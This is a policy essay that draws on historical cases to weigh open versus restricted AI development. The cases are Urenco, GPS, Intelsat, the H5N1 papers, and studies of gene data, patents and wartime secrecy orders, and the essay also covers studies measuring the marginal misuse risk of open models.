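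Official publication helped the Soviet programme too. In August 1945 the US government released the physicist Henry Smyth's account of the Manhattan Project, which Groves had supported partly to mark the limit of what could be said in public. Soviet officials printed 30,000 copies of a translation. The first edition mentioned an unexpected problem with the reactors at Hanford, and Groves had the reference removed from the second. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the Soviet government compared the editions and noticed the deletion, which may have helped its engineers.

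In 1970 Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed to develop centrifuges for enriching uranium through a commercial partnership, Urenco. A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, began working for a Dutch subcontractor in 1972. In 1974 he spent about two weeks at the Urenco plant in Almelo, translating secret German documents on an advanced centrifuge into Dutch. He returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 with designs and the names of suppliers, and his work there led to enriched uranium for Pakistan's bomb. His network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

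The three governments behind Urenco had agreed on strict secrecy, but a subcontractor's employee breached it. Sharing the technology helped give him access, because Dutch engineers needed German designs translated. A multinational laboratory would therefore have to screen contractors and translators as carefully as its own scientists. Urenco's centrifuges now also run in France and the United States under "black box" terms, which let operators use the machines without learning how they work.

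Khan still needed years and a large purchasing operation to turn drawings into working centrifuges. Someone who stole an AI model's weights would have the finished product and would need only enough computers to run it. Theft is therefore a greater danger for an AI laboratory that practises managed access than it was for Urenco, although weight theft is not a concern for a laboratory that publishes its weights.

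### Military money and civilian technology

In *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?* (2006), the economist Vernon Ruttan argued that American military research and purchasing were central to the development of several general-purpose technologies: mass production with interchangeable parts, aircraft, nuclear power, computers and semiconductors, the internet, and satellites. He thought that most would have come much later without this support, and that nuclear power might not have come at all. He doubted that the United States would make similar investments without the threat of a major war.

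Government purchasing mattered as much as research. In 1962 the US government bought essentially all the integrated circuits that American firms produced, mainly for missiles and spacecraft. By 1968 its share had fallen to about 37 percent, and the average price of a circuit had dropped from $50 to a little over $2.

Ruttan's list, like Mazzucato's, begins with technologies that succeeded. Japan and West Germany became leading makers of electronics and machinery after 1945 with far less military research. The economist David Mowery has argued that civilian benefits are largest when a technology is young, and shrink as military requirements diverge from commercial ones. Military buyers can also favour a design less suited to civilian use. Robin Cowan (1990) traced the worldwide dominance of light-water reactors partly to the US Navy, which chose them for submarines and so gave them a lead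 over designs that might have made better power stations. A military sponsor can keep results secret, as the United States did with many patent applications during the Second World War.

The ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, became a civilian technology in stages. The Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, paid universities and contractors to connect their computers, and the first message went between two California laboratories in October 1969. The engineers published their technical standards for anyone to use. In 1983 the Defense Department moved its operational traffic to a separate network, MILNET, which made it easier to leave the rest of the ARPANET to researchers. The National Science Foundation then built a larger academic network that was at first closed to most commercial traffic. By 1995 it had handed the main connections over to companies.

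The US military began developing GPS, the satellite positioning system, in 1973. In 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course, President Reagan promised that civilians could use the system for free. But the military worried that enemies would use it to aim missiles, so from 1990 it deliberately added errors to the civilian signal, which could make a user's calculated position wrong by about 100 metres.

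This form of managed access had two problems. During the Gulf War the armed forces ran short of military receivers, gave troops civilian ones, and had to switch the errors off. Meanwhile, the US Coast Guard was building stations to cancel the errors. Each station was at a precisely known location, so it could measure the signal's error and broadcast a correction to nearby ships. President Clinton ended the degradation on 1 May 2000, and civilian accuracy improved about tenfold overnight. By then the military could jam the civilian signal in a particular region while keeping its own encrypted one.

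Both systems became open once the armed forces had another way to protect what they needed. A published AI model doesn't allow this, since its developer can't jam it in one region. These programmes support the claim that public money can change what gets built, but they provide no evidence about shared governance because a single government was in charge. The European Union, Russia and China now have their own positioning systems, partly because they didn't want to depend on one that the American military controlled.

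### Intelsat

Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, shared its governance on terms that favoured the United States. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the Kennedy administration wanted a quick success in the space race, influence in developing countries, and an alternative to a monopoly by the telephone company AT&T. It sought partners because a system imposed by the United States would have been poor propaganda, and because many of the ground stations had to be in other countries. It could have built a system without them. COMSAT, the company that Congress created to build the system, raised 200 million dollars from investors and ordered the first satellite before any other country had signed.

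In 1964 the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries signed interim agreements to create Intelsat, a communications satellite system that COMSAT managed. Each member invested in proportion to its expected use and received votes in proportion to its investment, along with a financial return and free access to the system's inventions and technical data. Unlike ITER, Intelsat gave a country's firms a share of contracts in proportion to the country's investment only if their price and quality were competitive.

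Forethought gives the initial American share as 60.1 percent, but the share listed in the 1964 quotas is 61 percent, which fits the other rules better. New members could together take up to 17 percent, and the founders' shares would shrink in proportion. The American share could therefore fall no lower than 83 percent of 61 percent, or just over half, and nothing could pass without American consent.

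Fourteen kinds of important decision also needed votes worth 12.5 percent from members other than the United States. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 percent between them, so at least one European country had to agree. For some of these decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 percent if members had not agreed after 60 days. The United States could then go ahead with only those three partners, so Europe could delay these decisions but not block them. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

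The United States got these terms by promising to renegotiate them. The permanent agreement took effect in February 1973. It capped the American vote at 40 percent, transferred management from COMSAT to Intelsat by 1979, and gave members a procedure for setting up separate regional systems. The agreement needed ratification by two thirds of the interim members, holding two thirds of the quotas (*Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"*, United Nations Treaty Series, 1981). The United States still held more than half of the quotas, so it could have blocked the change, but it chose to give up its majority.

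The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and founded its own organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971. The Intersputnik treaty, published in the East German law gazette, Gesetzblatt der DDR (1972), describes an "open international organization" with its seat in Moscow. Intersputnik remained small. Intelsat achieved global coverage in 1969 and kept a near-monopoly of international satellite traffic for over a decade, although this owed much to the American lead in satellite technology. European governments had considered building a rival system but concluded that they lacked the technology.

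American control of rockets strengthened Intelsat's position for a time. When France and West Germany asked the United States to launch their Symphonie satellite in the early 1970s, it agreed only if they didn't use the satellite commercially. The dispute helped persuade European governments to develop their own rocket, Ariane. Regional satellite systems took some of Intelsat's business in the 1980s, and fibre-optic cables took much of its telephone traffic in the 1990s. Intelsat had to charge the same prices everywhere, so when competition forced prices down in rich countries, poor countries benefited too. But rich countries then had less reason to support Intelsat, and with the Cold War over, its members privatised it in 2001.

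Intelsat is better evidence than CERN that a multinational body can reach the frontier of a commercially valuable technology, which is why Forethought offers it as a template for AI. But it is weak evidence that such a body can restrain military use, because militaries built their own communications satellites and Intelsat did nothing to stop them.

### The influenza papers

In 2011 two teams funded by the US National Institutes of Health found ways to make H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. Ron Fouchier led one team, in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other, in Wisconsin. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. The experiments suggested that a few mutations might let it do so more easily.

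The papers went to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions but leave out the methods and mutations. The next month, influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments. The pause lasted about a year.

The board wanted legitimate researchers to receive the missing details in confidence. The NIH already shared patients' genetic records in a similar way, but nobody could set up a system for the influenza data in time. Officials would have had to decide who qualified in dozens of countries, including those where H5N1 was circulating and that had supplied samples of the virus. In February 2012 a World Health Organization meeting, made up largely of influenza specialists, favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. At the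 end of March the American board considered revised versions and approved Kawaoka's unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. Both appeared within three months.

The Dutch government told Fouchier that sending his paper to *Science* counted as exporting dual-use technology and required a licence. He applied under protest and received one in April. An American advisory panel, an international health body and a Dutch trade ministry had now considered the same research under different rules, and none of them had been involved when the work began.

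Supporters argued that publishing the mutations would help health workers recognise dangerous strains in the wild and test vaccines. Opponents thought few laboratories could use the information this way, and feared accidents as well as attacks. No known attack has used the papers, but this doesn't settle the dispute, because such attacks would be rare even if publication had made them more likely.

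Later policy put more emphasis on what to fund. Federal rules issued in March 2012 required agencies to review research on 15 dangerous agents and toxins if it involved any of seven kinds of experiment, such as making a pathogen easier to transmit. In 2014 the government suspended new funding for certain experiments with influenza and two coronaviruses, then lifted the suspension in 2017 with a new review process. In May 2025 President Trump ordered another suspension. A funder has the most power over a project before it starts, because it can refuse the money or change the experiment. By the time of the influenza papers, the government could only let the results be published or try to conceal them after many people had already seen them.

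### Where control came from

Urenco is the main case in which joint development itself provided control. All three partner governments have to approve exports of the technology, and Dutch objections delayed a contract to supply Brazil in the late 1970s. Joint ownership also gave West Germany an enrichment industry that its neighbours could monitor as co-owners. So sharing can restrain the partners, as long as each has a veto and values the joint project more than a national one. It didn't restrain Pakistan, which obtained the technology without being part of the agreement.

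States outside a joint project were controlled through inspection, scarce materials, or the dominance of one state. Inspection works best when a country must declare everything and the forbidden activity is hard to hide, but Iraq hid its nuclear weapons program for years. Scarce materials made inspection easier, but governments overestimated how long the scarcity would last. The United States tried to corner the world's high-grade uranium after the Second World War, yet the Soviet Union had a bomb within four years. Dominance by one state can work quickly, as it did with South Korea and Taiwan, but it lasts only until others find alternatives, and using it gives them a reason to look for some.

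Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent of uranium in AI. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that many steps in making them depend on one to three companies, while each of the nuclear goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. This concentration is one reason people have called for an "IAEA for AI". Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, also list the Authority proposed in 1946 among their precedents. But governments owned the nuclear plants in 1946, whereas companies own most of today's chips, which also have many harmless uses. Controlling chips also restricts the training of models more effectively than their use. Inspectors might find a data centre large enough to train a frontier model, but a published model can run on far less equipment,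 in places they are unlikely to visit.

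## Natural experiments on open release, secrecy and public funding

Owners tend to restrict inventions they expect to be valuable, and governments tend to hide those that look dangerous. A simple comparison of open and closed inventions is therefore weak evidence of what the restriction did. Natural experiments can avoid this problem, and the best-known one comes from the race to sequence the human genome.

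### Celera's genes

Celera sequenced 1,682 of the 27,882 known genes before the public project did, and it could restrict their use until the public project sequenced them too. That happened for all of them by 2003, so no restriction lasted more than about two years. Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, estimated that these restrictions reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30 percent.

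Celera relied on contracts to control how its data was used. Anyone could view the data online or order it on a free DVD after agreeing not to sell it or pass it on. Academics could use it for research and publish what they found. A company that wanted to sell a product based on one of the genes had to negotiate a licence. Drug companies reportedly paid between 5 and 15 million dollars a year for access, even though they knew the genes would soon be free. When the public project resequenced a gene, it posted its own copy, which researchers could use without dealing with Celera.

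Williams counted papers on links between each gene and a human trait, such as HTT and Huntington's disease. She also recorded whether scientists had found any such link and whether a laboratory offered a diagnostic test for it by 2009. The tests are a useful check on the paper counts because companies publish less than universities but have to advertise what they sell.

Her simplest comparison is between Celera's genes and 2,851 others that the public project sequenced in 2001, the year Celera published its draft. By 2009, the Celera genes averaged 1.24 papers each, compared with 2.12 for the others. About 3 percent of the Celera genes had a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4 percent of the others.

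Those gaps exaggerate the effect because some public laboratories had targeted genes with known medical importance and left less promising ones for Celera. Celera's genes had attracted fewer papers even before anyone sequenced them. When Williams adjusted for these earlier papers, the gap fell from 0.88 to 0.33 papers per gene. The 95 percent confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about 0.13 to 0.52. The gap in tests fell from 2.3 to 1.4 percentage points, with an interval of about 0.4 to 2.4.

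Earlier papers are only a rough guide to a gene's promise, so Williams next followed each gene over time, which removes the effect of any constant differences between genes. While Celera controlled a gene, scientists published about 0.11 fewer papers on it per year (interval 0.09 to 0.13). The average for all genes was 0.24 papers per year. Publication increased in the first year after the public copy appeared and stayed at the higher level. If scientists had only been waiting to publish finished work, there would have been a burst of papers and then a decline.

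Resequencing freed researchers from Celera's terms, but it also put the gene into a public database that geneticists already used. Some of the increase may have come from the convenience of that database.

Finally, Williams compared Celera's genes with one another. The public project resequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and 635 in 2003, and the number of earlier papers on a gene did not predict the year it was resequenced. The two groups looked alike in 2001, but the genes that became public in 2002 then pulled ahead. The later group caught up in papers per year, but for years afterwards a smaller share of its genes had a known link to a trait. The extra year of restriction seems to have caused the loss of a year of research that was never recovered, though the gap is statistically significant by the usual test only in 2007 and 2008. NBER's *How Intellectual Property Rights Affect Innovation*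 (2011), a summary of an early version of the study, suggests that discoveries become cheaper once some knowledge about a gene exists, so a late start can have lasting effects.

The headline figure of 20 to 30 percent is a reasonable summary, but the adjusted estimates range from about 12 to 45 percent of the average, depending on the outcome and the method. Using the unadjusted gaps, Williams calculates that Celera's genes would have had 1,400 more papers and 40 more tests if they had matched the others. With the adjusted gaps, the loss is about 550 papers and 24 tests.

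Even this may overstate the total loss to science. If scientists move ten papers' worth of work from Celera's genes to public ones, the gap between the groups widens by twenty papers while the total stays the same. In that case, the restrictions changed the direction of research more than its quantity. That could still do harm, because scientists would be choosing genes for their legal status rather than their medical promise.

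The results also don't show that the world would have been better off without Celera, since its entry sped up the public project. Williams suggests that a government could have paid the company a lump sum and released the genes immediately. Such a buyout would be cheaper than building a public laboratory wherever a company has already done the work and is willing to sell.

The losses are surprising because Celera and its customers both stood to gain from a deal. Williams points to several obstacles. A company with an idea for a test had to describe it to Celera, which made tests of its own and could copy it. Celera didn't know what a test would cost to develop, so it could easily ask for too much. In chemicals and pharmaceuticals, firms sign only about 23 percent of licences before the research starts. A firm that waits until afterwards bargains from a weak position because it has already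 spent its money. Academics also hesitated, although Celera allowed their research. One scientist told Williams that she wasn't sure whether she could share the data with her graduate students.

Celera's terms were a mild form of managed access. Academics could use the data for free if they accepted conditions, and companies had to negotiate. Managed access for safety has a different purpose, but the same uncertainty could deter its legitimate users.

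### Gene patents

Patents on genes seem to have done much less harm. *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (Sampat and Williams, 2019) matched the gene sequences in successful and unsuccessful American patent applications with later research and commercial investment. Patented genes had looked more valuable than others even before they were patented, so simply comparing them with unpatented genes would have made patents look good for research, the opposite of the bias in the Celera data.

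They dealt with this in two ways. First, they compared genes in successful applications with genes in applications that the patent office rejected, since somebody had thought both worth claiming. Second, they used the fact that some patent examiners grant more applications than others, and applicants have little influence over which examiner they get. If patents held back research, genes whose applications happened to go to more lenient examiners should have attracted less of it.

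Neither method found an important effect. The comparison with rejected applications was precise enough to show that a loss on Celera's scale was unlikely, but the examiner comparison was less precise. The main weakness is that even an application that is eventually rejected may discourage people during the years it is pending. The study estimates the effect of granting a patent to someone who has applied for one, and the effect of allowing no gene patents at all might be different.

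One likely reason for the contrast with Celera is that the patent office publishes patented sequences, so scientists can read them without signing anything. The patent owner then has to discover any infringement and decide whether suing a university is worth the trouble. Celera's users accepted its conditions before they saw the data, so the company could identify them and they knew the terms.

On average, gene patents do not seem to have created the anticommons that Heller and Eisenberg feared, which agrees with the interviews by Walsh and colleagues. A public laboratory might encourage more later work by making its data easy to obtain than by giving up its patents.

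### Research mice and Bell's patents

Two further studies cover owners who had to loosen their terms. In the 1990s the chemical company DuPont controlled rights to two technologies for engineering laboratory mice: the OncoMouse, which is prone to cancer, and Cre-lox, a method for switching off a gene in chosen tissues. DuPont wanted a share of the sales of any product from research with the mice, and it limited how scientists could pass them to colleagues. In 1998 and 1999 the NIH persuaded DuPont to let academics share the mice for non-commercial research on much easier terms.

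Fiona Murray and colleagues studied the change in "Of Mice and Academics", a paper they first circulated in 2008. They compared citations, before and after the agreements, to articles that had introduced particular engineered mice. As a comparison group, they used mice made by other methods, which the agreements did not affect. Williams puts the increase in citations at 20 to 40 percent, close to her own estimate for Celera.

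The new work was also more varied. Much of the increase came from researchers and institutions that had not used the mice before, and they studied topics that earlier users had not. Openness therefore affected the direction of research, although the NIH did not choose the new topics. It probably couldn't have predicted them either, which is what one would expect if Nelson was right about uncertainty in research. The study's main weakness is that the NIH negotiated over mice that scientists were already complaining about, so interest in them might have grown anyway. Citations are also an imperfect measure of whether researchers used the mice.

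The other case began in 1949, when the US government brought an antitrust suit against the Bell System, which ran most of the country's telephones and made its own equipment. The settlement of January 1956 required Bell to license all of its nearly 8,000 existing patents free of charge. The patents covered far more than telephones, because Bell Labs worked in fields ranging from materials to electronics. In "How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation", published in 2020, Martin Watzinger and colleagues compared these patents with other companies' patents of the same age, in the same technical class and with a similar number of earlier citations.

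Over the next five years, other companies' citations to Bell's patents rose by about 17 percent relative to the comparison group. Most of the increase came from young and small companies, and all of it came from outside telecommunications. In telephone equipment, where Bell still bought from its own subsidiary, free access to the patents had no detectable effect, presumably because rival manufacturers had almost no one to sell to.

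The settlement also barred Bell from most other businesses. Companies in those fields may have invested because they no longer feared Bell as a competitor, and the study can't fully separate this from the effect of the licences. Still, the lack of any effect in telephones suggests that free access to a technology does little for companies that lack something else they need, such as customers or, for users of an open AI model, enough computing power.

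None of these openings required public development. Bell was a private monopoly, and the NIH obtained better terms for the mice by negotiation.

### Wartime secrecy orders

Secrecy restricts access to an invention more than a patent or a contract does, because outsiders may not even learn that the invention exists. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) studies a large American secrecy programme. From July 1940 the US Patent Office could order inventors to keep their inventions secret if publication might harm public safety or defence. An inventor who received an order got no patent while it lasted, could not appeal, and risked up to two years in prison for disclosing the invention. The inventor's only recourse was to offer the invention to the government and ask for payment later.

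The office issued about 11,200 orders, covering roughly one application in 25. They applied to inventions in fields such as radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber, most of which had commercial as well as military value. On 30 November 1945 the office cancelled nearly all of them. The main exceptions were orders on nuclear inventions, and Gross leaves the Manhattan Project's patents out of his analysis.

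Officials chose important inventions to keep secret, so secret patents eventually received about one and a half times as many citations as typical ones. To separate the effect of secrecy from this selection, Gross uses the date when the secrecy orders were cancelled en masse. An inventor who applied in 1940 could be silenced for five years, and one who applied in mid-1945 for only a few months. He compares later citations to secret and ordinary patents from the same year and technical class, then checks whether secret patents did relatively worse in the early years, when secrecy could last longer.

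Among inventors outside the government's main research programme, secret patents from 1940 were about 6.5 percentage points less likely than ordinary ones ever to receive a citation, a result on the border of statistical significance. The disadvantage faded for later applications and then reversed. Gross puts the difference between 1940 and 1945 at nearly 15 percent. Applications that officials reviewed but did not make secret show no such pattern, which suggests that secrecy caused it, rather than the kind of invention that officials chose to review.

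The effect disappears, however, when Gross looks at all patents together, because inventions by the government's own research contractors show no loss. This may be because contractors could get permission to share secret work with suppliers. Still, a result that appears in only one group deserves more caution than one that appears throughout. The method also assumes that officials did not become choosier during the war, and Gross finds little sign that they did.

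The loss, which Gross calls a "missing generation" of invention, came mostly from patents that other inventors would have filed three or four years later. After that, long-hidden inventions attracted about as much follow-on work as the rest, so they had not been permanently forgotten. His citation measure is imperfect because the Patent Office began printing citations only in 1947, and examiners rather than inventors chose most of them. He therefore also tracked new technical words in patent titles and found a similar pattern.

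Secrecy also affected the firms that received the orders. A firm with half of its wartime applications in a field under secrecy orders was about 13 percentage points less likely to patent in that field between 1946 and 1950 than a firm with almost none under such orders (confidence interval about 5 to 22). The effect was still about 12 points in the late 1950s. It was larger for small firms and for those without a government research contract. Some firms may have kept inventing and held the results as trade secrets, but large firms are usually the ones that can do this, and their patenting fell less.

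Products based on secret patents were also late. Gross searched Du Pont's catalogues for chemical terms that had first appeared in the titles of wartime patents. About a tenth of the terms from ordinary patents appeared there, but almost none from secret patents did in 1944 or 1946. By 1949 the difference had disappeared. Other companies may have sold similar products in the meantime, so the delay was a clearer loss for Du Pont than for its customers.

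To find out whether the orders kept technology hidden, Gross measured how often new words from secret patents appeared in other patents and in books scanned by Google. Relative to other new words, they were no more common until 1945 than before the war. Their use then jumped and stayed high, so the orders had apparently kept these ideas out of print.

This test measures whether information stayed out of public view, not whether enemies had it. By the same measure, the atomic bomb project would have looked well hidden in 1944, when Klaus Fuchs was passing its secrets to Soviet agents. Gross's results support secrecy as a way to stop casual copying, but they don't show that it stopped a determined government.

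The wartime programme was also far broader than any peacetime one. Between 2005 and 2015 the Patent Office issued secrecy orders on 1,171 of 5.8 million applications, or about one in 5,000. In 2012 it asked for comments on using the orders to protect economic security too, and industry groups objected that this would deprive inventors of technical information. The evidence partly supports their objection, though Gross notes that the technologies with the most wartime orders were growing quickly before and after the war, so the total damage may have been limited.

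### Why some restrictions cost more than others

The word "closed" covers arrangements with quite different effects, as the following table shows.

| Restriction | Who could see the result | Who could use it in research | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celera's contracts | Anyone who accepted the terms | Academics, without passing it on | 20–30% less later research and product development |
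| Gene patents | Anyone | In practice, most academics | No important effect |
| DuPont's mouse terms | Anyone could read the papers, but the mice were hard to get | Academics who accepted the conditions | 20–40% more citations once the terms eased |
| Bell's patents | Anyone | Licensees | About 17% more citations once licences were free, none of it in telecommunications |
| Secrecy orders | Only people with official permission | Only people with official permission | Fewer citations for long-hidden inventions from outside the main research programme |

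The percentages are not directly comparable, because one concerns patent citations and the other diagnostic tests. But the loss from secrecy is not obviously larger than the loss from Celera's contracts, which is unexpected because secrecy is far stricter. The war may explain this, since the inventions that mattered most reached the military and its suppliers, and much other research had stopped anyway.

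Celera's contracts and DuPont's terms both required researchers to make a promise before they could get access to a useful resource, while gene patents did not. The lesson for funders is that the details of access can matter as much as the choice between open and closed. A short standard agreement that graduate students are clearly allowed to rely on might avoid part of the loss, although none of these studies tested one.

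### Grants from the NIH

Studies of public funding have a different problem. Governments give more money to fields that already look promising, so any patents that follow might have come anyway. Pierre Azoulay and colleagues used the NIH's rules to get around this problem in their 2019 article, "Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting".

Committees of scientists rank NIH proposals by quality, but separate institutes hold the money, and most of them specialise in a disease or part of the body. A diabetes proposal and a cancer proposal might both rank in the top 15 percent. If the cancer institute has received many stronger proposals that year, its money runs out before it reaches the cancer proposal, while the diabetes proposal is funded. Some areas of science therefore get more money than others for reasons unrelated to their promise.

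Azoulay and colleagues traced grants to the scientific papers they funded, and those papers to the company patents that cite them. An extra 10 million dollars for a research area led to about 2.7 more patents by drug and biotechnology companies. The estimate is statistically significant and takes into account that public money may have replaced some private research. Its main weakness is that most patents are worth little and a few are worth billions, so the count is not a reliable measure of new treatments. The estimate also comes from grants near the funding cut-off, which may be a poor guide to what a large new laboratory would achieve.

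About half of the additional patents concerned a different disease from the one the grant was for. This is good evidence for the old argument that basic research has benefits in unexpected places. It also limits how far public funding can direct private research. If Congress spends more on cancer, companies will do more research as a result, but much of it will be on other diseases.

### Defence and civilian research

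In a 2023 working paper, "The Returns to Government R&D", Andrew Fieldhouse and Karel Mertens studied research budgets at five large US federal agencies since the Second World War. They picked out big changes that Congress had made for reasons other than the state of the economy, such as the expansion after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, and followed productivity across the whole American economy for years afterwards.

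Increases in publicly funded civilian research were followed by more innovation and, after a long delay, by higher business productivity. The first version of the study estimated an annual return of 150 to 300 percent, and a revision narrowed the range to between 140 and 210 percent. At 150 percent, each dollar added to the stock of this research raises output by $1.50 a year. Few other public investments are likely to return as much, which suggests that governments spend too little on it. The study found no clear productivity gain from defence research.

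The method relies on a few episodes, notably the space programme, and much else happened in the decade or more before the effects appeared. Defence research may also have a fair return that productivity statistics miss, since its purpose is to win or prevent wars. But the contrast between defence and civilian research is still relevant to how governments direct public money. If it is right, a dollar for the NIH or NASA did more for the civilian economy than a dollar for weapons, even after counting the civilian uses of military inventions.

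Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen reached a more favourable view of defence research in "The Intellectual Spoils of War?", which first appeared in 2019. They compared industries across rich countries and firms within France. Wars and elections change a country's defence budget for reasons unrelated to any one industry's prospects, and some industries, such as aerospace, always receive a large share. Moretti and colleagues could therefore predict how much extra public research money each industry would get when the total rose, and they used only this predicted part of the funding in their analysis.

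They found that a 10 percent increase in publicly funded research raised an industry's own research spending by about 5 percent, though estimates ranged from roughly 4 to 6 percent across versions of the paper. Companies hired more research staff, so the money did not just push up salaries. The effect in dollars depends on how much companies and the government already spend. If companies spend $100 and the government $20, an extra $2 of public money brings in $5 of private money, or $2.50 per public dollar. If both spend $20, it brings in only $1, or 50 cents per public dollar. Even if public funding clearly increases private research spending, the amount remains uncertain, because both figures are higher than the 10 to 30 cents per dollar in the studies ITIF cites.

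The weakest assumption is that defence budgets affect company research only through research grants and contracts. A government that pays for more aircraft research usually buys more aircraft too, and a company may invest in research because it expects those orders.

Productivity also rose in the industries that received the money. This can be consistent with Fieldhouse and Mertens, because if the aerospace industry hires engineers away from companies that make medical equipment, aerospace may gain while the economy as a whole does not. The evidence that public funding influences the direction of research is fairly strong, because private money followed public money into the same industries. There was also some sign that one country's public research encouraged companies in the same industry abroad, which supports the argument for sharing the cost.

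### Specified and open topics

Governments that fund research can say exactly what they want or ask researchers for ideas. The US Air Force tried both in a programme of contracts reserved for small businesses. The programme's conventional topics described a particular technology, such as a coating for a certain kind of aircraft. In 2018 the Air Force added open topics, under which firms could propose anything that might be useful to it. "Open" refers to the choice of subject, and firms did not have to publish their results.

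Sabrina Howell and colleagues evaluated the change in a 2021 working paper, "Opening Up Military Innovation". Officials score each proposal and fund those above a cut-off, so firms just above and just below it should be similar. Winning a contract on an open topic raised a firm's chance of later raising venture capital by about 5 percentage points, and its chance of winning a regular defence contract outside the small-business programme by 7 or 8 points. Both effects were large compared with how often such firms normally succeed. Winning on a conventional topic had no detectable effect on either outcome, although it made a firm more likely to win further awards of the same kind.

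Open topics attracted younger firms, many of which had never worked for the military, so it is hard to tell whether the freedom helped or the programme drew better applicants. Howell and colleagues found that conventional topics with looser wording also did better, which suggests that the freedom itself helped. However, the open programme was only a few years old, and venture capital reflects investors' hopes. A specified topic can also be worthwhile without interesting any investor, because the Air Force may need the product, such as a coating.

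Supporters of a public AI laboratory often have particular neglected products in mind, such as auditing tools or models for minority languages. The Air Force results suggest that officials should describe the problem and leave the solution to others. These results are less helpful for work with no commercial buyer, because much of that work would have counted as a failure in the study.

### Misuse in the data

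All these studies measure things that people want more of, such as papers, citations, products, research spending and productivity, and none measures misuse. A citation counts as a benefit whatever the citing work is for, so a paper on making influenza more contagious would look like a success if it led to ten more papers on the same subject. Howell and colleagues treat a contract with the Air Force as a good outcome, but an adversary of the United States would consider it a harm.

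Leaving out harm from misuse is less serious for the studies of gene sequences and mice with cancer, because these are of little use to a criminal and the benefits of opening them were probably close to the full effect. The estimates are harder to apply to a technology that can do serious damage. Gross studied military inventions, but he measured the drawbacks of secrecy and whether the public could read about the inventions, not whether anyone came to harm after November 1945.

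Adding misuse to the list of outcomes would also be hard, because serious cases are rare. Suppose that each of Celera's 1,682 genes had a one-in-10,000 chance per year of enabling an attack while restricted, and twice that when public. The expected number of attacks over nine years would be 1.5 under restriction and 3 under openness. But even if openness made no difference, three or more attacks would occur by chance about one time in five. Williams had enough genes to detect a drop from 5 percent to 3 percent in the share with a diagnostic test. She would have needed many times more to detect a doubling of something so rare.

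Yet rare harms can outweigh the benefits that these studies measure. If open release leads to follow-on work worth 100, and restriction would reduce that to 75, the benefit of release is 25. If release also adds a one-in-1,000 chance of damage worth 25,000, the expected harm is also 25 and cancels the benefit.

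## Measurements of the risk from openly released AI

Serious attacks are too rare to provide useful statistics, so researchers study the risk of open models indirectly. Some have people do a task with or without a model and compare the results. Others test the models themselves and estimate how long open models take to match closed ones.

### Comparing a model with existing tools

Someone planning an attack without AI still has search engines, textbooks and ready-made hacking tools, so a decision about release should depend on marginal risk, the risk that open models add. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed a method for assessing this in a February 2024 paper, "On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models". An analyst first describes the threat, then sets out the risk and the defences that would exist without open models. Next, the analyst looks for evidence of marginal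 risk and asks how easily people could defend against it.

Kapoor and colleagues found that most earlier studies of misuse had skipped some of these steps. They judged that open image generators had clearly made fake intimate pictures a bigger problem, but that open language models had so far added little to the risk from automated searches for software flaws. In July 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration took the same approach and advised monitoring open models rather than restricting them.

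Suppose 200 people a year attempt some crime, 5 percent succeed using existing tools, and each success does damage worth 1 million, for a total of 10 million a year. If an open model raises the success rate to 7 percent, its marginal risk is 4 million. If another 100 people also try because of the model, the marginal risk is 11 million. Researchers can estimate the success rate with experiments, but the number of people who would try is mostly guesswork.

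The measured risk of a release also depends on the baseline. If seven successive releases each raise the risk by 10 percent, the risk nearly doubles, although each release looks minor compared with the one before. For a public laboratory, the right baseline is what people could do if it published nothing, including with models that other developers are about to release.

### A trial in a biology laboratory

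Two studies from early 2024, by RAND and OpenAI, tested on paper whether language models helped people plan biological attacks. Neither found a statistically significant benefit. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested in a real laboratory whether language models helped novices do biology tasks.

The study recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. The participants attempted five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. Of these participants, 77, chosen at random, could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, while the other 76 could use only the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology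 questions. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Four people with models (5.2 percent) and five without (6.6 percent) completed the three core tasks. The models seemed most useful for growing cells, where 69 percent of the model group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the others. That difference was just short of statistical significance. People with models also got further on average, and a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Both groups still rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

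So few people finished that the main comparison is only weak evidence that models make no difference. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 percent. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. After the fact, they pooled all five tasks and estimated that models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a moderate one is quite possible. The laboratory also supplied the equipment and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

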